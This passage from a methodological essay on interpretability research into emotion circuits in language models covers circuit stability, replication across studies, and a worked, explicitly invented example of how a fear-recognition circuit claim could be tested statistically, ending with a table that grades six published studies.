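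Part of the variety among circuits also comes from using too weak a criterion. Another search method produced circuits with an overlap as low as 0.06 when they only had to choose the right name, but the lowest overlap was 0.34 when they had to match the full model's probabilities for every next word.

Researchers could run a similar search for emotion by excluding Chenxi Wang and colleagues' 560 components and looking for another set that produces anger equally well. Finding one would show that the published set isn't the only way to control the tone, though the model might normally use only one of the two sets.

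### Stable roles and changing components

Some researchers reply that the algorithm matters more than the list of components. If one head copies names early in training and another does so later, the model may still use the same algorithm. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) supports this for the indirect-object task. The researchers worked out the algorithm in the fully trained Pythia-160m model, developed measurements of its steps, and applied them to earlier training checkpoints. Heads joined and left the circuit, but the measurements showed no dramatic change in the algorithm. Larger Pythia models also scored high on these measurements.

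This also gives researchers a way to compare different models. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) argues that parts of two models must at least have matching functions to count as doing "the same thing". *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) reports that six language models share a single direction for subject-verb agreement, although they implement it differently. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) proposes a way to test whether two models share an explanation without first finding it. The replications of emotion vectors similarly compare how emotions are arranged, so they don't need to match heads.

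The reply is only useful if the roles are defined precisely, because almost any head could count as one that "carries emotional information". A testable role might be to attend to the words that describe the triggering event and write along the anger direction at the last token. A researcher would set numerical thresholds for the attention and the writing before repeating the search, then count how many heads on each new list meet both. Randomly chosen heads from the same layers should meet both much less often.

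A harder test would be to swap the different groups of heads that two searches return for the same role. The circuit's faithfulness should stay about the same. If it falls, the groups differ in some way that the description of the role leaves out.

### What the emotion studies repeated

Researchers who study emotion in language models have mostly found a set of components once and tested it on new texts, or repeated the whole analysis in another model.

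| Study | What the researchers varied | What they compared |
|---|---|---|
| Chenxi Wang and colleagues | Events, model | Effects of the same components on new events, and results of the whole procedure in a second model |
| Du and colleagues | Synthesis cases | Share of the emotional shift that the same components restore |
| Shu and colleagues | Prompt wording, SAE, model | Accuracy with the same features, and number of features per SAE |
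| Tak and colleagues | Prompt wording, model | Layers where patching works |

These are useful tests of whether a result generalizes. But none of these main results compares components selected from different samples, so they don't show how stable the lists are.

In the closest thing to a repeated search, Lee and colleagues and Zheng and colleagues both looked for low-entropy neurons in the same Llama model. Their results differ on where these neurons are and what effect they have. The two teams used different dialogues, and their entropy formulas, as printed, also differ. Running both formulas on both sets of dialogues would show which difference matters.

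Chenxi Wang and colleagues could do a first check of their set with little new computation. The emotion directions and the component scores are both averages over events, so the researchers could resample the events many times, recompute both from recorded activations, and report how often each of the 560 components is selected again.

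## How an emotion circuit claim could be verified

A single study could combine these checks. Suppose a researcher searches an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download and modify) and proposes a circuit for recognizing fear. The circuit, data, thresholds and results in this example are invented.

The circuit has 40 components in three groups:

| Components | Where they act | Proposed role |
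|---|---|---|
| 20 threat neurons, layers 6 to 10 | Words that reveal a danger | Write a threat signal when something could harm the writer |
| 8 gathering heads, layers 12 to 15 | Last token | Attend to those words and copy the threat signal |
| 12 fear neurons, layers 16 to 20 | Last token | Respond to the copied signal and raise the logit of "fear" |

The claim also includes two connections, from the threat neurons to the gathering heads and from the gathering heads to the fear neurons.

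These roles can be tested by the errors they predict. If the threat neurons respond to danger whether or not the writer notices it, the model should often answer "fear" for a text like "While I photographed the lake, a bear stood a few steps behind me. I hummed and packed up my lunch." If the model rarely makes this mistake, something outside the proposed circuit must be adjusting the answer based on what the writer knows.

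### The behaviour and the texts

The behaviour is naming the writer's emotion from six options: fear, anger, sadness, disgust, surprise and relief. Each fear text has a twin that implies one of the other emotions, as in this pair:

- **Fear:** "I live alone with my son. At 3 a.m. I heard the front door open. He had been upstairs since ten."
- **Relief:** "I live alone with my son. At 3 a.m. I heard the front door open. He had been missing since ten."

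The two texts in each pair differ by only one word, and the more alarming word is in the relief text, so a component that only detects alarming words would push the model toward the wrong answer. Five readers who don't know the intended emotions label every text. The researcher keeps a pair only if at least four of them choose the intended emotion for both texts and the model also gets both right.

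The output measure is the logit of "fear" minus the logit of the twin's emotion. It averages +2.5 on the fear texts and −2.5 on their twins, so changing the emotion changes the measure by 5.0 on average.

Each of the 90 topics has five pairs, one for each emotion other than fear. The researcher uses 30 topics to find the circuit and keeps the other 60, by different writers, to test it. Because the test topics are new, the circuit can't pass just by responding to topics from the search, such as burglaries or dogs. The researcher should run a simulation beforehand to check whether 60 topics are enough. Keeman estimated that the test for topic effects needed about three times as many vignettes as it had.

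The test texts must be kept out of the search for components as well as any later training. Shu and colleagues set aside 20% of their texts to test the trained multipliers, but they describe selecting the features on the combined dataset, so the test texts may have influenced the selection. Their results on two outside datasets avoid this problem. The average F1 score rose from 0.41 to 0.46 on one and from 0.43 to 0.49 on the other, a little over half the gain on the main dataset.

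### Thresholds before results

Before running anything on the test pairs, the researcher publishes the list of components, their roles and the results that would count against the claim:

| Test | Result that would count against the claim |
|---|---|
| Circuit alone | It reproduces less than 80% or more than 120% of the normal difference between twins |
| Circuit removed | The score falls by less than half of that difference |
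| Each part removed | The effect is no larger than that of removing an irrelevant component |
| Each connection cut | Less than half of the sending group's effect passes through the connection |
| Matched random sets | Enough of them do as well to give a p-value above 0.0083 |
| Other emotions | The score for any of them falls by more than 10% |
| Unrelated language tasks | Removing the circuit does more harm than removing matched random sets |

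Another researcher might reasonably choose 70% or 90% instead of 80%, but publishing the threshold in advance prevents anyone from deciding that 60% is enough after seeing a result of 62%.

### The circuit alone and the model without it

To run the circuit alone, the researcher gives the model a fear text and replaces the output of every component outside the circuit with its output on the twin. If all the components had their twin outputs, the score would be −2.5, because the two prompts end with the same token. With the 40 components running normally, the score is +0.6. The normalized faithfulness is

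$$\frac{0.6 - (-2.5)}{2.5 - (-2.5)} = \frac{3.1}{5.0} = 0.62$$

This is below 0.80, so it counts against the claim. The circuit carries much of the information that distinguishes fear from the other emotions, but the model needs other components for the rest.

To remove the circuit, the researcher does the reverse, giving the 40 components their twin outputs and letting the rest of the model run normally. The score falls by 2.6, from +2.5 to −0.1. This drop is 52% of the normal difference, which just passes.

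The circuit restores 3.1 on its own, but the model loses only 2.6 without it. These numbers would be equal if the components' effects were additive, so other components probably make up for part of the loss. Repeating the search with the circuit removed could find them.

Removing a circuit provides only weak evidence on its own, as Shi and colleagues found when they tested circuits from earlier research. Removing the greater-than or indirect-object circuit did more damage than removing the whole model when they replaced activations with those from an altered text, but not when they set activations to zero. Removing the docstring circuit did not do significantly more damage than removing random circuits of the same size drawn from the whole model. The researcher should therefore repeat the removal, replacing outputs with their averages, to check that the conclusion holds.

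### Removing parts and cutting connections

The researcher next removes each of the 40 components in turn, both from the full model and from the circuit running alone, where backup components outside the circuit can't compensate for the removal.

Removing even an irrelevant component is likely to have some effect, so the measured effects need a baseline. Shi and colleagues' minimality test used 10,000 randomly added edges for the greater-than and indirect-object circuits and 1,000 for the others. For the fear circuit, the researcher can add a random head or neuron, then measure the effect of removing it. With 40 components to test, the corrected significance threshold is 0.05/40 = 0.00125, which requires at least 799 random additions.

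In this example, 33 components matter more than the additions but seven don't, which counts against including them. The researcher could drop those seven, but would then have used the test data to choose the smaller circuit and would need new pairs to confirm it.

To test what each part does, the researcher has the model answer with arbitrary letters instead of emotion words. Removing the threat neurons or the gathering heads still lowers the score, but removing the fear neurons no longer does. The fear neurons therefore seem to promote the word "fear", while the other two groups contribute to recognizing the emotion.

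For the connections, the researcher uses path patching to give the gathering heads the input they would receive if the threat neurons had their twin outputs. Everything else still receives the threat neurons' normal outputs. The results for the two connections are:

| Connection | Loss from removing the whole sending group | Loss from cutting only the connection | Share through the connection |
|---|---|---|---|
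| Threat neurons to gathering heads | 1.2 | 0.9 | 75% |
| Gathering heads to fear neurons | 1.5 | 0.3 | 20% |

The connection from the threat neurons to the gathering heads passes the test. The connection from the gathering heads to the fear neurons fails, because most of the heads' effect reaches the answer by another route. Without this test, the circuit diagram would have looked convincing even though its last step was wrong.

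Among the studies of emotion features, Shu and colleagues' restoration experiments come closest to this, but they don't isolate a connection in the same way. Shu and colleagues also zeroed the downstream features directly, and in all 42 combinations of model and emotion, this lowered the emotion's logit more than zeroing the upstream features did. The downstream features may therefore also receive emotion information from other sources, though ablating later features tends to do more damage anyway.

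### Comparing the circuit with random sets

Each random set has the same number of heads and neurons from each layer as the circuit. The researcher also matches its components to the circuit's by the length of their outputs and by how much those outputs differ between twins. Some of the circuit's components may be too unusual to have a close match, and the paper should report how many.

The researcher draws 999 such sets and runs each one alone on the test pairs. If $b$ of the $n$ random sets do at least as well as the proposed circuit, the permutation p-value is

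$$p = \frac{b+1}{n+1}$$

The added 1 counts the proposed circuit as one of the sets. If it were no different from the random sets, it would be equally likely to take any place in a ranking of all 1,000. None of the 999 reaches a faithfulness of 0.62, so

$$p = \frac{0+1}{999+1} = 0.001$$

Suppose the researcher proposes a circuit for each of the six emotions. Testing six circuits makes it more likely that at least one will get a low p-value by chance, so the Bonferroni correction divides the usual threshold of 0.05 by six, giving 0.0083. The fear circuit passes easily. It would still pass if seven random sets had done as well as it did (p = 0.008), but not if eight had (p = 0.009).

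The smallest possible p-value depends on the number of random sets. With 99 sets it is 0.01, which is too high for any circuit to pass the corrected threshold. Chenxi Wang and colleagues averaged over ten random draws. With ten draws, the smallest possible p-value in this test would be 1/11, or about 0.09.

Shi and colleagues instead tested whether a circuit beats at least 90% of random circuits. If it beats all 100 that they draw, the p-value is $0.9^{100}$, or about 0.00003. This is much smaller than 0.001 only because the test rules out a weaker possibility, that the circuit beats fewer than 90% of random circuits.

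A small p-value does not mean the effect is large. Suppose the best of the 999 random sets has a faithfulness of 0.11. A circuit with a faithfulness of 0.15 would get the same p-value of 0.001 as the fear circuit, even though it would leave out 85% of the behaviour. Shu and colleagues compared seven models before and after training the multipliers, using a test whose smallest possible p-value for that many models is 1/128, or 0.0078. The F1 score rose by 0.27 for disgust and by 0.14 for surprise, but both gains have that same p-value because every model improved.

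The researcher should report the faithfulness with a confidence interval. The five pairs on each topic resemble each other, so the calculation should treat the 60 topics, not the 300 pairs, as the independent observations. If faithfulness varies between topics with a standard deviation of 0.20, the standard error is $0.20/\sqrt{60} \approx 0.026$ and the 95% interval around 0.62 is about 0.57 to 0.67. The whole interval is below 0.80, so the circuit is clearly incomplete, although it performs far better than random sets.

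Even a meaningless selection can beat random sets, so the researcher also uses the same method to find 40 components that distinguish past from future events, then tests them on fear. If they do nearly as well as the proposed circuit, the circuit isn't specific to fear.

### Other emotions and unrelated tasks

To test the other emotions, the researcher removes the circuit and runs the model on new pairs that don't involve fear. The scores fall by 2% to 6% for anger, sadness, disgust and relief, but by 18% for surprise, which is more than the 10% allowed. The threat neurons may respond to sudden events in general, which the researcher could test with pleasant surprises.

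The unrelated tasks should include one with the same prompt format, such as naming the time of day when the events take place. This is a stricter control than the first-word task that Tak and colleagues used. Tests of verb agreement and of perplexity on ordinary writing would reveal more general damage.

Shu and colleagues' results show why these tests are necessary. In the 12-billion-parameter base version of Gemma 3, training multipliers for selected features raised the average F1 score for emotion recognition from 0.65 to 0.71, and steering with emotion vectors raised it to 0.69. The two methods look about equally good by that measure, but the multipliers left perplexity almost unchanged (11.19 before and 11.15 after), while the emotion vectors raised it to 16.52.

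In the invented study, removing the fear circuit harms the unrelated tasks no more than removing random sets does. The results would support calling the 40 components a localized set that contributes to recognizing fear, with one confirmed connection, but would refute the claim that they form the proposed fear circuit. The researcher would need to add the missing components, explain how the gathering heads affect the answer, and test the revised circuit on new topics.

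### Testing emotion expression

Fearful replies are open-ended text, so no single logit can measure the effect of a circuit that produces them. The prompts also need to change. Each pair could describe one situation where the model should answer as a frightened person and one where it should answer as a calm person, without naming either emotion.

To test the circuit alone, the researcher can write two replies in advance with the same content, one frightened and one calm, and measure how much more probable the model makes the frightened one. This gives one number per pair, and the calculations for faithfulness and random sets work as before.

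The researcher still needs to remove the circuit and let the model write freely, because a change in probability may not produce a noticeable change in tone. Judges then read the replies in random order. They shouldn't know which emotion the researcher intended, or whether a reply came from the normal model, the model without the circuit, or the model without a random set of components. They label each reply with one of the six emotions, "neutral" or "unclear", and separately rate whether it makes sense. Without that rating, a circuit could appear to control fear just because removing it makes the text incoherent.

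Chenxi Wang and colleagues' judge was not blinded to the target emotion, because its prompt named it. A judge given the target may accept an ambiguous reply as fearful when it would have labeled the same reply sad or surprised if asked to choose from several emotions. The researchers also checked the labels by hand, which helps, but people who know the target can make the same mistake.

Human judges are preferable, but a judge model can rate many more replies. The researcher could have people label a random sample from every condition and report how often their labels match the judge model's. Agreement should be similar across conditions, because a judge that is accurate on normal replies may be unreliable on the odd text that an altered model writes.

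Suppose the blinded judges identify fear in 82% of replies from the normal model, 79% after random sets of components are removed, and 35% after the circuit is removed. That would be good evidence that the model normally uses the circuit to express fear. If the figure after removing the circuit were 75%, the claim would be doubtful even if an internal fear score had dropped sharply.

### How the published studies compare

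The table below grades six studies on these criteria. "Tested" means the researchers ran the test on the parts of the model they named, whatever the result. "Partly" means they ran a narrower version. "Not reported" doesn't mean the claim would fail. The grades for Chenxi Wang and colleagues apply to the 2025 version of their paper.

Several grades depend on details of the experiments. Tak et al. and Keeman get "partly" for random sets because they removed layers throughout the model, so the layers they consider important can be compared with the others. Chenxi Wang et al. compared their components with random ones on internal scores but not on the text. They also zeroed the top-ranked components in each layer, but not the final set of 560. Lee et al. and Chenxi Wang et al. measured how much the sets for different emotions overlap, which is only indirect evidence about specificity. Shu et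 al. tested unrelated tasks after adjusting the features, not after removing them. Tigges et al. studied positive and negative sentiment, so they had no other emotions to compare.

| Criterion | Tigges and colleagues | Tak and colleagues | Lee and colleagues | Chenxi Wang and colleagues | Shu and colleagues | Keeman |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same topics for different emotions | Tested | Not reported | Tested | Tested | Not reported | Partly |
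| Emotion words removed | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Partly | Partly | Tested |
| Separate discovery and test texts | Partly | Partly | Tested | Tested | Partly | Partly |
| Thresholds published in advance | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| Roles of the parts | Tested | Partly | Not reported | Not reported | Partly | Partly |
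| Circuit or set alone | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| Circuit or set removed | Tested | Tested | Tested | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Each part removed | Partly | Tested | Partly | Partly | Tested | Tested |
| Each connection cut | Partly | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Partly | Not reported |
| Matched random sets | Not reported | Partly | Not reported | Partly | Not reported | Partly |
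| Other emotions | Not reported | Not reported | Partly | Partly | Tested | Not reported |
| Unrelated language tasks | Not reported | Partly | Not reported | Not reported | Partly | Not reported |
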